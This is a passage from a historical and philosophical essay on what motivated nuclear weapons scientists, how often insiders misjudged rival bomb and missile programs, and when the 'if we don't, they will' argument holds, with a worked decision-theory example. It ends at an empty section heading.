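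Some people wanted the hydrogen bomb before anyone knew how to build it. In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Bethe said that there was no clear technical program when President Truman approved the project in January 1950. Another witness, quoted in Time's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE*, said his "overpowering reason" for wanting the bomb was the fear of waking up one day to news of such an explosion off Siberia. Oppenheimer had seen both motives, the science and the rival, among the bomb's promoters. In an October 1949 letter, he wrote that the project had long been dear to Teller's heart, while the physicist Ernest Lawrence had convinced himself that the Russians would soon build the weapon and that "we had better beat them to it."

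Robert Serber, Oppenheimer's right-hand man at Los Alamos, left no such explanation. In *Pure science, no apologies* (Times Higher Education, 1998), a review of Serber's memoir, Rotblat reported that Serber's co-author, the historian Robert Crease, was unhappy that the book contained no moral justification and drafted an outline of one, which Serber rejected. Rotblat thought Serber belonged to an old school that left the consequences of research to others. That may be right, but Serber may simply have disagreed with Rotblat's belief that scientists must account for their work in public. He may also have rejected the outline because he thought the war against Japan needed no defense.

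### The refugees and Hitler

Szilard's fear of Germany is well documented. In a memo of September 21, 1942, which appears in the same Los Alamos magazine, he complained that the Met Lab was too slow and warned of "disaster upon the world if the Germans are ready before we are." He wrote that the president had delegated responsibility down a chain that ended with Compton, and that everyone below Compton could "lead a very pleasant life" doing an assigned task. He thought the people who had started the work had a duty to see that the bomb was ready in time.

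Fear that Germany was ahead also influenced which security risks the project accepted. John Lansdale, a wartime security officer, testified in 1954 that the project knowingly employed some people whom his office suspected of being Communists. He said their work was important and that he had believed the Germans were far ahead.

Harold Agnew, a young physicist who flew on the Hiroshima mission and later directed Los Alamos, was critical of the refugees. In interviews from 1985, published in the San Diego Reader's *Manhattan Project alums in San Diego reflect on Hiroshima*, he said that the senior scientists who wanted a demonstration knew people murdered by the Nazis but nobody fighting in the Pacific, so after Germany's surrender "they began to get cold feet." One would expect that reaction from people who had been working against Hitler. But not every refugee reacted this way, since Teller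 and Bethe kept working and did not join the protest. Some protesters were not refugees. William Nierenberg, an American graduate student at Oak Ridge, drafted his own appeal for a demonstration without knowing about Szilard's.

Scientific curiosity can't be the whole explanation either. In *The Atomic Scientists, the Sense of Wonder, and the Bomb*, Fiege argues that wonder at nature drove the physicists to the discoveries behind the bomb, but he grants that it did not compel them to make a weapon. His examples of childhood wonder include Lise Meitner, who puzzled over the colors of oil on a puddle and later refused to work on the bomb, and Isidor Rabi, who was terrified by a rising moon and later chose to work on radar.

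### Sakharov's ranking

Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb who later became a dissident, tried to rank his motives in his memoirs, which the American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution* quotes. He said that nobody asked in 1948 whether he wanted to take part, but that the energy he brought to the work was his own. One reason was the chance to do "superb physics," though he said he could easily have found another theoretical problem to amuse him. The most important was an "inner certainty that this work was indispensable." In a passage quoted in *More on Sakharov's World as a Weapons Maker*, he described the work as preserving the world balance through mutual deterrence.

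Sakharov's conduct before 1948 fits this ranking badly. According to the institute's *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, he declined invitations to join the atomic bomb project in 1946 and 1947 because he did not want to leave fundamental science or his teacher, Igor Tamm. The United States was then the only country with the bomb, so anyone who cared about balance had more reason to join than at any later time. Sakharov became involved only when the government gave Tamm a group to study the hydrogen bomb. His certainty may have grown with the work. He suspected something similar himself, writing that because he had already given so much to the cause, he was unwittingly "creating an illusory world to justify myself."

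*Patriotic Work*, in the London Review of Books, describes Sakharov as blindly absorbed in what he called a theoretician's paradise and points to his rewards, including election to the Academy of Sciences at 32. According to sakharov.space, he stayed in weapons work until July 1968, when the authorities removed him as politically unreliable.

### Livermore in the 1980s

Interviews with people still doing the work avoid some problems of memoirs. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist and former antinuclear activist, moved to Livermore, California, in 1987 and spent about two years studying the scientists at its weapons laboratory. He had no security clearance, so he never saw them design anything. Gusterson says in his talk *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?* that he began with one designer, who named five colleagues, and that referrals led him to dozens more. He also shared houses with laboratory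 employees and met others at churches, in bars and on sports teams. These methods gave him unusual access, but people tend to recommend their friends, so his sample may leave out isolated or unhappy employees.

He had expected right-wing Republicans but found more liberals than conservatives, including people who had protested against the Vietnam War. Asked why they had taken the job, they talked about the relaxed atmosphere, the teamwork, the supercomputers and the lasers, and said little about politics. MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* adds that many wanted to escape low university pay and endless grant proposals without losing their freedom by going into industry.

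There were exceptions. Gusterson told the New York Times that the first designer he met had escaped from North Korea as a young man and wanted to help fight communism (*Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists*, Dreifus, 2002). Another, a former Vietnam War protester, had finished graduate school when physics jobs were scarce, which narrowed his choices. A moral argument helped him choose nuclear over conventional weapons. He thought that conventional weapons actually killed people, while his would save lives by strengthening deterrence.

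Until 1992 the work centered on nuclear tests. Gusterson told Helen Caldicott, a physician and antinuclear campaigner, that designers competed for a place among about eighteen tests a year and sometimes worked eighty-hour weeks as their test approached. After the test they often felt let down. Nearly all were sure that nobody would ever use the weapons.

This belief in deterrence resembles the rival-threat argument, but it doesn't depend on any particular rival, so good news about the Soviet Union could not refute it. Working at Livermore may also have helped produce the belief. Gusterson writes in *Nuclear Rites* that the laboratory reshaped its employees' identities and turned even their fears "to the service of nuclear deterrence," in a passage reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, a critic of the laboratories.

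The same book quotes Donald King, a former administrator who thought most employees had simply needed work and taken a good salary. King had quit and joined the antinuclear movement, so he had little reason to flatter his former colleagues. But in *At Peace With The Bomb*, a physicist who had spent his career in the weapons establishment also stressed the pay, security and generous pensions. Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, summarizes the historian Benjamin Wilson's argument that academics outside the programs also gained power and money by advising the government on weapons during the Cold War.

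### Theodore Taylor

Theodore Taylor, who designed fission bombs at Los Alamos until 1956, called the work "fun, pure and simple" in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Ted Taylor's Interview*, conducted by Richard Rhodes in about 1992. He didn't remember the Korean War adding any pressure. He had loved explosions since he was a boy with a chemistry set, and he came to think of this as an addiction. In *Theodore B. Taylor* (Sheff), he recalled being disappointed when his calculations showed that a bomb would not destroy a larger area.

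Elsewhere in the Rhodes interview, Taylor said that the designers had driven the arms race in the 1950s by "always holding out the possibility" that the other side would get a weapon first. He said he never had to make this argument himself, but he understood that somebody had to keep making it. He had to justify his work only to his mother, and he told her that the bombs would abolish war.

Some of his own evidence counts against this account. He told Sheff that he had originally believed in deterrence, and he argued for it in a letter to his parents from Los Alamos. He was also active in civil defense and worried that the Russians meant to conquer the world. So he seems to have believed in the threat, but not to have designed bombs because of it.

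Taylor turned against nuclear weapons in late 1965, when he learned in a Pentagon job how many there were and how often officials lied about them. Like Feynman and Wilson, he was judging his younger self, and people can do this more harshly when remorse is in fashion. Hugh Bradner, who worked on implosion at Los Alamos, told the San Diego interviewer that hardly anyone at the time voiced anguish about using the bomb, and that it "only gradually" became popular "to wear sackcloth."

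### What each motive predicts

The test of what people do when a threat disappears can be extended to other changes in their circumstances.

| Main motive | The threat fades | The technical problem is solved | An equally interesting civilian problem is on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of a rival | Stops, or needs a new rival | Stays until the country has the weapons it needs | Refuses while the threat lasts |
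| Interest in the science | Carries on | Loses interest, or looks for a harder problem | Is willing to switch |
| Pay and career | Carries on while the money lasts | Carries on if the job is safe | Goes where the prospects are better |

On the first prediction, the scientists' response to the German surrender is weak evidence that the science motivated them more than the rival did, because the war with Japan was still going on.

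The Met Lab offers some evidence that the science was the motive. Its scientists protested after finishing their main technical work, which is roughly the order Oppenheimer described, with success first and argument afterward. But the timing may instead reflect the approaching decision about using the bomb on Japan, which was coming whether or not they had finished.

Sakharov and Taylor bear on the third. Sakharov chose civilian physics in 1946 and 1947, when he was free to choose. His later claim that he could have found another problem is weaker evidence, because by then he could not have left. In 1956 Taylor moved to General Atomic, a private company, where he worked on a research reactor and on Orion, a proposed spacecraft propelled by nuclear explosions. The Cold War was far from over, so the move fits a love of explosions better than fear of the Russians. Money doesn't explain his return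 to weapons in 1964, since the Pentagon job cut his salary from $40,000 to $25,000.

The third prediction is harder to test at the weapons laboratories, because scientists could work on civilian problems there too. *At Peace With The Bomb* reports that its author spent most of his first eighteen years there on the kind of physics that university professors publish.

### The laboratories after 1991

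American weapons designers lost their main rival when the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, and they lost their favorite experiment when the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992.

Gusterson found them upset about the experiment. They talked about being "thrown away," and one put a sign on his office door saying "Will work for food." Their anxiety eased after the Clinton administration agreed to buy expensive machines to simulate parts of a nuclear explosion. According to Gusterson's talk, the United States later spent more on nuclear weapons research, adjusted for inflation, than it had on average during the Cold War, and employed about as many weapons scientists.

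Another anthropologist, McNamara, spent six years at Los Alamos from 1997 and reports similar worries in *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006). An engineer told her, "we *are* dinosaurs." Another, whose office was full of souvenirs from twenty years of tests, asked her how to "save a dying culture." He found it hard to attract new staff now that he couldn't promise them challenging work, as one would expect if the challenge had drawn people in.

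If fear of the Soviet Union had been the main motive, we might expect more of these people to have considered their work finished and left after it collapsed. But Russia still had thousands of warheads, and McNamara found that deterrence remained a powerful motive at the laboratories. Someone who sincerely thought the weapons kept the peace would also have worried about a stockpile that nobody could test. People with mortgages and few other job prospects would have had financial reasons to be anxious. The budgets are even weaker evidence of the scientists' motives, because presidents and Congress set them.

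In the 2000s, until Congress cut off the money, officials planned a Reliable Replacement Warhead that would be sturdier than the delicate Cold War weapons, whose aging parts were hard to replace exactly. Gusterson told Caldicott that the plan was also meant "to give younger designers something to do" so that they could learn to design a weapon. Keeping designers in practice had become a reason to design a bomb. That makes sense as a precaution against some future enemy, but nobody had to say who the enemy was anymore.

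## How accurate are weapons scientists' beliefs about rival programs?

Whatever their deeper motives, scientists who say they are responding to a rival are making a factual claim that can be wrong. In the best-known cases, insiders had to judge a secret program from little evidence and learned the truth only later.

| Rival program | What insiders believed | What was true | How and when they found out |
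|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's atomic bomb, seen by the Allies | Germany might be ahead and might drop bombs in 1943 | A small research effort without a working reactor | German papers found in November 1944; laboratories seized in spring 1945 |
| The Allied atomic bomb, seen by German physicists | Nobody could finish a bomb during the war | First test in July 1945 | BBC broadcast, August 6, 1945 |
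| The Soviet atomic bomb, seen by Americans | Groves: up to 20 years; Szilard, Bethe and Seitz: 5 or 6 years; CIA: probably mid-1953 | First test on August 29, 1949 | Air samples, September 1949 |
| The Soviet hydrogen bomb, seen by American advisers | Perhaps not within ten years of 1949 | Tests in 1953 and 1955 | The tests themselves; Soviet memoirs and histories decades later |
| Soviet long-range missiles, seen by Americans | 50 to 200 by mid-1961 | About four launchers | Satellite photographs, 1961 |

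### Germany's bomb

The early fear of Germany was reasonable. German chemists had discovered fission, and Wellerstein thinks the German and American programs were in similar positions until 1942. The programs diverged just as the fear peaked. In June 1942, the month Compton warned of German bombs within a year, German physicists told the armaments minister, Albert Speer, that they would need at least three to five years to build a bomb with the resources they had. The government then gave up on a bomb, according to the introduction to German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* (1945). Wellerstein adds that the Germans thought anyone else was extremely unlikely to succeed.

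The clues that reached the Allies were ambiguous. Germany was accumulating heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and according to The New York Review of Books, the only use anyone could think of for it was to cause a uranium chain reaction. The Germans did want a chain reaction, but for a reactor. Reactors can also make plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, so a cautious officer could not ignore the heavy water. The Nuclear Museum reports that two Italian physicists, Edoardo Amaldi and Gian Carlo Wick, told Allied officers a German bomb would have taken at least a decade, but they had done no atomic research for Germany and were guessing. According to the Federation of American Scientists, British scientists discovered in the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb. They made no great effort to alert their American colleagues, who did not accept what they were told.

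The Alsos mission could settle the question because it had physical evidence. Its scientists inspected laboratories, interviewed German physicists and tested river water for the radioactivity a large reactor would have left. Their most important find was a set of documents at Strasbourg in November 1944. In a passage quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, Goudsmit wrote years later that these were "irrefutable" proof that Germany had no atomic weapons and lagged far behind in reactor research. But Wellerstein notes that even Goudsmit was unsure of this conclusion until further investigations confirmed it, so Goudsmit seems to have remembered being more certain than he was.

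### Farm Hall

German physicists made the opposite mistake about the Allies. From July 1945 the Allies held ten German scientists, including Werner Heisenberg and Otto Hahn, at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. The transcripts became public in 1992, according to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*. The transcripts are unusually good evidence because they show what the scientists said before they had time to adjust their memories.

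Until August 6, the prisoners believed they were far ahead of the Allies, according to Bernstein and Cassidy's *Bomb Apologetics*. When Hahn told the others at dinner that the BBC had reported an atomic bomb, Heisenberg answered, "I don't believe a word of the whole thing." He suggested that some American dilettante had bluffed the authorities. Hahn had not expected a bomb for another twenty years. The prisoners accepted the news only after hearing the official announcement at nine o'clock.

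Later that evening Hahn asked how such a bomb could work, and Heisenberg tried to calculate how much uranium-235 it would need. Uranium-235 is the rare form of uranium that sustains a fast chain reaction. Each fission releases about two neutrons, so about 80 doublings would produce enough neutrons to split all the nuclei in roughly a kilogram. Heisenberg thought a neutron would travel about 6 centimeters between collisions. He treated its path as a random walk, in which the distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps. This gave him a uranium ball with a radius of 6 × √80, or about 54 centimeters. He said the ball would weigh about a ton. Bernstein and Cassidy point out that it would weigh 13 tons, more than any bomber of the war could carry.

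The method was wrong too. The critical mass, the smallest amount that will sustain a chain reaction, depends on how many neutrons escape before causing another fission, so the critical radius is much closer to the length of one step. Heisenberg worked out a better calculation for his colleagues by August 14.

Heisenberg seems to have ruled out a bomb without calculating how much uranium-235 it would need, rather than because he got the calculation wrong. When Hahn reminded him that he used to give a figure of 50 kilograms, Heisenberg admitted that he had never worked it out, because he never believed anyone could obtain pure uranium-235. Germany couldn't separate the uranium, and he assumed that nobody else could either. Karl Wirtz, another of the prisoners, said that Germany had put one man on the problem, while the Allies might have had ten thousand.

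The German scientists had also had hints of American work. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, Heisenberg's protégé, recalled a letter from 1940 in which an acquaintance said he was separating isotopes for General Electric. Heisenberg gave two accounts of what he had believed. On August 6, 1945, he recalled that about a year earlier, when the Foreign Office heard of an American threat to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden, he had said with complete conviction that it was impossible. The next day he recalled telling an SS official in July 1944 that an American bomb was "absolutely possible." He may have given different answers on the two occasions, but the second account was also much less embarrassing after Hiroshima.

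Von Weizsäcker soon told his fellow prisoners that they had not built the bomb because the physicists did not want to, "on principle." Hahn told him he didn't believe it. Max von Laue, who had done no fission research, later recalled that this explanation developed in conversations over meals, and that he never heard anyone mention an ethical point of view. Bernstein and Cassidy reject the explanation, partly because von Weizsäcker had voluntarily given the German army an idea for a bomb fuel in 1940. They think the Germans had convinced themselves that a bomb was not feasible in wartime.

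The belief that Germany was close to a bomb has nevertheless persisted. In *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, an article in the CIA's journal, Steury (2005) states in passing that Heisenberg was on the verge of building one when the Americans captured him. This is very hard to reconcile with the fact that Heisenberg had never calculated how much uranium a bomb would need.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

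After Hiroshima, Americans wanted to know how long they would be the only ones with the bomb. Groves knew as much as anyone about building one, and Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* compares three estimates he gave in three months. In September 1945 he estimated that the Soviets would need three years for the science and five for the industry, or seven to ten in all at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that a great power would need five to twenty years. In November he told the Senate that the Soviets would need fifteen to twenty years if they worked in complete secrecy, and more likely twenty.

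Physicists who had known their Soviet colleagues before the war expected a Soviet bomb sooner. Szilard told Congress that it might take six years, and in 1946 Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five, which both meant about 1951. Franck's committee came closest, having allowed three or four years in June 1945 for another country to overcome the American head start. But other physicists were as wrong as Groves. Compton said in 1948 that he wouldn't be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970. Oppenheimer wrote that year that they would not have one "for a long time to come," a prediction he called "a bad guess" at his 1954 hearing.

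Groves had good reasons for his long estimate. According to War on the Rocks, testimony from American industrialists made him more confident of it. One of them, Rafferty, thought the Soviets would need at least ten years to build an American-style uranium enrichment plant without American knowledge. By 1948 Groves was writing that they would need a decade even with the complete blueprints of the Manhattan Project. But the Soviets had American secrets from spies such as Klaus Fuchs, and their first bomb copied the plutonium weapon dropped on Nagasaki, so it did not have to wait for an enrichment plant.

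Gordin argues that Groves was right about what would slow the Soviets down: too little uranium, ruined factories and a population that also needed food and housing. Groves underestimated Stalin's ability to force the whole economy to serve the project and to strip eastern Europe of industrial equipment. The physicists predicted more accurately partly because they thought mostly about physics, which was the easier part of the problem.

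The CIA's analysts included nuclear physicists and engineers, many of whom had worked in the Manhattan Project's intelligence section. Steury writes that their projections of when the Soviets would have a bomb "became more precise but less accurate." In October 1946 they expected one between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they thought mid-1950 was the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable.

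They did have some evidence that the Soviet program was struggling. According to Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, the CIA learned that "the highest Soviet authority" had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. But their main reason for thinking so was that the United States and Britain controlled nearly all the known high-grade uranium ore, and prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had very little.

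Then a source inside a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States produced three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure could be used to extract uranium metal from ore, and such a large quantity had no non-nuclear use. The shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, far more than the known reserves could supply. The analysts trusted the geological surveys and concluded that the Soviet program was going badly. But the Soviets had been mining new deposits in the Urals since at least 1946.

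Five days before the Soviet test of August 29, 1949, CIA analysts repeated their estimate that the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb was mid-1953. On September 3 an American weather plane on a routine flight from Japan to Alaska picked up traces of the explosion. According to Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, the analysts gave the same estimate again three days before Truman announced the test to the public. The agency's director told Congress that he did not think they had been "taken by surprise," since the error was only a few months (quoted by the National Security Archive). The earliest date the CIA had given was off by a few months, but its most probable date was off by almost four years.

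### The hydrogen bomb

A few weeks later the Atomic Energy Commission asked Oppenheimer's committee whether the United States should answer with an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949) unanimously advised against it. The committee did not oppose nuclear weapons in general, and in the same report it asked for more work on battlefield atomic bombs and for studies of how to produce more bomb material. It also thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years.

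Six of the eight members who signed wanted the United States to promise unconditionally never to build the hydrogen bomb. They wrote that because there was no limit to its power, it "might become a weapon of genocide." They answered the rival-threat argument by saying that American work on the bomb would not deter the Soviets from building their own, and that if the Soviets used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They thought it "by no means certain" that the Soviets would produce a hydrogen bomb within a decade, and hoped that American restraint would set an example.

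The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build the weapon. Their proposal did not require much trust, because they expected that the United States could detect a test by any country that broke the pledge and would still have its own atomic bombs.

Truman rejected this advice in January 1950. The Soviet Union was already interested in a hydrogen bomb. In October 1945 Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, had ordered a physicist to question Niels Bohr about a superbomb, according to Physics Today, and Sakharov had joined a hydrogen bomb group in 1948. Goncharov writes in *The Race Accelerates* that within four days of Truman's directive, a Soviet government committee met to discuss how to ensure progress on the Soviet bomb. The timing suggests that the American decision sped up the Soviet work, but it doesn't show that American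 restraint would have stopped it. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, there is no evidence that Stalin and his scientists ever hesitated.

Sakharov was sure that Moscow would have gone ahead even if the United States had decided not to build the bomb. In a passage quoted in Military Wiki's *Andrei Sakharov*, he wrote that Moscow would have taken such a decision as either a clever feint or stupidity. In both cases, the response would have been to "avoid the trap and immediately take advantage of the enemy's stupidity." The magazine article *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) reports that he also dismissed Fermi and Rabi's proposal for an agreement.

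Sakharov was a junior physicist in 1949 and had no part in Stalin's decisions. He was also writing decades later about a weapon he had helped to build, so he had a motive to think that the race was unavoidable. But by then he had become one of the Soviet government's best-known critics, and he was agreeing with Teller, whom he opposed on nuclear testing and missile defense. His judgment also fits what the Soviets were already doing. So the rival-threat argument may have been right in this case, at least in its claim that the rival would build the weapon whatever the United States did.

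The advisers could still have been right that the country could safely wait. Truman's directive led to a full-scale American test 33 months later, in November 1952. If the United States had started only after the Soviet test of August 1953 and worked at the same speed, it would have reached a full-scale test by about May 1956. The 1953 Soviet device was what the 1990 article calls a "big boosted fission bomb," and the Soviets tested a design comparable to the American one only in November 1955, so they would have led by about six months. This calculation is rough. Without American tests to react to, the Soviets might have worked more slowly, or Stalin might have exploited even a short lead.

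The same dates make it hard to say how wrong the American forecasts were. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* describes the United States as shocked by the Soviet test of August 1953, which came only nine months after the American one. By the stricter definition in the 1990 article, the gap was three years. Both dates were well within the decade that Oppenheimer's committee had thought the Soviets might need.

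Soviet scientists had a more accurate picture of the Americans. In *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions*, von Hippel (2017) writes that Sakharov and his American counterparts both justified their work by the danger that the other country would have a monopoly. Each side was right that the other was working on the bomb, and its own work gave the other more reason to fear it.

### The missile gap

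In October 1957 the Soviet Union used a long-range missile to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and many Americans concluded that the Soviets would soon have far more missiles than the United States. In August 1960 the CIA expected the Soviets to have about 150 intercontinental missiles in place by mid-1961. The Air Force expected about 200, and the Army and Navy about 50. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his campaign for president that year.

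By September 1961, photographs from the new Corona spy satellites had cut the official estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, but the real number was about four. The Soviets had found their first missile too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers and were waiting for a better one. The forecasters had mostly estimated what Soviet factories could produce, which was a poor guide to what Soviet leaders had decided to build.

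Intelligence officers and generals made more of these forecasts than weapons scientists did, but scientists relied on them when arguing about what the country needed. Later missile forecasts had the same weakness. Von Hippel describes a 1998 commission under Donald Rumsfeld, which reported that Iran and North Korea could have intercontinental missiles within five years. Neither had one by 2003. It is hard to call the forecast false, because the commission had said only that they "could," but it had already served its purpose by 2002, when the United States withdrew from the treaty that limited missile defenses.

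### Why these beliefs go wrong

Secrecy is the obvious cause of mistaken beliefs about rival programs. Gordin writes that the United States had no agents in the Soviet Union in the late 1940s. In 1949 the CIA began training former Soviet citizens to parachute back in, but the Soviets arrested and shot almost all of them, and the Americans did not trust the few who sent information. The Americans also could not learn much from what Soviet leaders said. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, hinted in November 1947 that the bomb was no longer a secret, almost two years before the Soviets had one. A government without a bomb gains from exaggerating its progress to deter an attack, and after a successful test it may gain from keeping quiet.

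Governments also kept secrets from their own forecasters. Few people knew how much of the world's uranium Groves controlled, and agencies did not pool what they knew. None of the forecasts Gordin reviews explicitly allowed for Soviet spying, which was also secret. As a result, access to secrets did not make people more accurate. Gordin finds that people who knew more classified information tended to expect the Soviet bomb to take longer, and that the shorter estimates were more accurate. Groves's uranium monopoly was real, for example, but knowing about it made him overconfident.

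Worst-case planning explains much of the error about Germany, since Groves demanded proof that there was no German bomb before he would stop preparing for one. Wellerstein observes that a German bomb was such an unacceptable possibility that Groves could use it "to justify nearly anything." Planning for the worst case can be a sensible precaution, but it becomes a mistake when people start to treat that case as the most likely one. For the Soviet bomb, however, the worst-case forecast was the most accurate. In June 1947 CIA analysts calculated that if the Soviets kept pace with the Manhattan Project, they could have a bomb by January 1950 at the earliest. The first Soviet test came only five months before that date.

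Forecasters also judged rivals by their own knowledge and experience. Compton assumed that German physicists knew what he knew and would act on it, while Heisenberg assumed that the Americans faced the same limits he did. The CIA based its timetable for the Soviet project on the American one, although the Soviets knew that a bomb would work and the Americans had not. Groves, a builder, focused on the construction problem, while the physicists focused on the physics. This habit could make a rival look stronger or weaker than it was, depending on how the forecaster's own program was going.

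Many forecasters also had an interest in the answer. Gordin notes that the Air Force, which would deliver the American bombs, expected a Soviet bomb early, while the Navy, which may have feared becoming obsolete, expected it late. The two services differed in the same direction over missiles in 1960. Scientists were not neutral either. Szilard wanted international control of atomic energy, and the case for it was stronger if the American monopoly would be short. His estimate was still better than Groves's, so having an interest in an answer does not make it wrong.

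Some of the disagreement arose because "having the bomb" could mean understanding the design, running a reactor, testing a device or owning a stockpile. Gordin thinks this vagueness is why so many people could agree on an estimate of five years, and why some of them kept giving it in 1945, 1947 and 1949. He sees a similar problem in today's forecasts of artificial general intelligence, where companies keep their work secret and nobody has settled what the term means.

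These cases don't show how often insiders are wrong. Historians write about them because the mistakes were large and had serious consequences, while accurate estimates that changed nothing are easy to forget. British intelligence was right about Germany by the end of 1943, and in 1964 the United States announced China's first nuclear test a few weeks before it happened. Adding other cases, such as Soviet beliefs about American biological weapons or current estimates of China's AI, would not make the sample random. Americans overestimated the German bomb and the Soviet missiles but underestimated the Soviet atomic bomb, so an insider can't correct for these errors simply by assuming that the threat is smaller than officials say.

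## When is the argument sound?

A scientist who can't be sure what a rival is doing still has to decide whether to help build the weapon. Written out in full, the rival-threat argument has five premises:

1. The rival is trying to build the weapon.
2. It would succeed in time, before the other country could catch up or protect itself.
3. The rival having the weapon alone would be worse than both countries having it.
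4. The country's own program would deter the rival more than it would provoke it.
5. No safer option would work as well.

### Objections and replies

Outsiders can't see into a secret program and have often been wrong about whether one exists. A defender can reply that the argument doesn't require certainty, because even a modest chance of catastrophe can justify a precaution, as Groves reasoned in January 1944. The reply is fair, but it makes the argument very hard to refute, and Groves was still relying on it after British intelligence had dismissed the German program.

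The claim about timing leaves out the option of keeping up research and starting to build only when the rival does. If the United States had waited for the Soviet hydrogen device of 1953 before building its own, it might have trailed by about six months, with a large stock of atomic bombs to protect it. But a short lead is harmless only if the rival can't use it to win. In 1939 no country had atomic bombs to retaliate with, so Rotblat had more reason to fear coming second than Oppenheimer's committee had in 1949.

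A rival's monopoly may not be worse than a standoff. Two armed countries can destroy each other by accident, while a sole owner may hold back, as the United States did in the four years after Nagasaki. Which is worse arguably depends on the owner. Few people in 1939 would have trusted Hitler to hold back, and Soviet physicists could say the same about the country that had bombed Hiroshima. The comparison also changes if the owners might lose control of what they build, as some researchers fear with AI.

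Franck's committee argued that a weapons program can provoke a rival. Sakharov argued that a rival may build the weapon regardless, as he was sure Stalin would have done with the hydrogen bomb. Both could be right about different rivals, or about the same rival at different times.

People easily overlook the last premise because they tend to compare building the weapon with doing nothing. Franck's committee proposed accounting for every pound of uranium, and Fermi and Rabi proposed a pledge that other countries could not break without a detectable test. The objection to such agreements is that a secret cheat would leave the honest side worst off. This objection is stronger the more likely the cheat is to escape detection and the longer the honest side would need to catch up.

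### A worked example

Suppose a country gives each outcome a score, with zero for a world in which nobody has the weapon. The numbers are invented.

| | Rival does not build | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Country does not build | 0 | −100 |
| Country builds | −10 | −40 |

Suppose also that the rival has a 60 percent chance of building if the country abstains and a 90 percent chance if the country builds. Abstaining scores 0.6 × −100, or −60. Building scores (0.9 × −40) + (0.1 × −10), or −37. The country should build, even though its program makes a rival weapon more likely.

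A less determined rival might have a 10 percent chance of building if the country abstains and a 70 percent chance if the country builds. Abstaining now scores −10, and building scores (0.7 × −40) + (0.3 × −10), or −31. The outcomes have the same values as before, but the country should abstain because the rival responds differently.

If *p* is the chance that the rival builds when the country abstains and *q* is the chance that it builds when the country builds, abstaining scores −100*p* and building scores −10 − 30*q*. Building is therefore better when *p* is greater than 0.1 + 0.3*q*. With these values, a country should build if *p* is above 40 percent, however much its program provokes the rival, and abstain if *p* is below 10 percent. Between those figures, the choice depends on how likely the rival is to build in response. When *p* is 30 percent, for example, building is better only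 if *q* is below two in three.

The scores matter as much as the chances. If the rival's monopoly were worth −50 instead of −100, abstaining in the first case would score −30, and the country should no longer build. A third option can also change the answer. On the original values, an agreement that left a 30 percent chance of the rival secretly getting the weapon alone would score −30, which is better than the −37 for building.

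The example also assumes that the country's program works. If it provokes the first rival and then fails, the country faces a 90 percent chance of a rival monopoly, which scores −90. The program is therefore worth starting only if its chance of success is at least about 57 percent.

A country that acts on "if we don't, they will" can make it true. Starting a program against the second rival was a mistake, but suppose the country started one anyway and this raised the rival's chance of building the weapon to 70 percent. If canceling the program would not lower that chance again, canceling scores −70 and finishing scores −31. Scientists could then be right to finish a weapon that their country was wrong to begin.

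### The security dilemma

Political scientists call it a "security dilemma" when the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less secure, so that they arm too. This can happen even if neither side wants a war. The problem is worst when a defensive weapon looks the same as an offensive one. Rotblat wanted a bomb only to deter Hitler, but nobody outside the project could have told his bomb from one meant for a surprise attack. Secrecy adds to the problem, because a government can't reassure others about a program it denies having.

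Game theory describes two versions of this situation, and the table above can produce either. With the current payoffs, a country that expects its rival to abstain should abstain too, since 0 is better than −10. If it expects the rival to build, it should build, since −40 is better than −100. When both sides have these preferences, this is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. Both would most prefer that nobody build, and each builds only out of fear that the other will.

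If having the weapon alone is worth +10 instead of −10, building is better whatever the rival does. If the rival has the same preferences, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma, where both build and end up at −40, although both would have preferred 0.

In an assurance game, each side will hold back if it is confident that the other isn't building, and inspections might provide that confidence. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would still be tempted to cheat, so an agreement also needs penalties that make a monopoly less attractive. Even an assurance game requires a lot of trust. If the two sides choose without seeing or influencing each other's decisions, the original values favor building once the chance that the rival builds exceeds one in seven, so two governments that sincerely want a world without the weapon could easily both build it.

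Franck's committee thought it was in something like an assurance game, since it believed that every great power had reason to want an agreement and that only mistrust stood in the way. Sakharov said Moscow would have exploited American restraint, which is closer to a prisoner's dilemma. Groves's belief that the United States would be safer if it kept its lead is also closer to one. If even one side prefers a monopoly to mutual restraint, reassurance won't be enough. A scientist can't tell which game a rival is in just because it is building a weapon, since a frightened state and an ambitious one would both build it.

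### George the chemist

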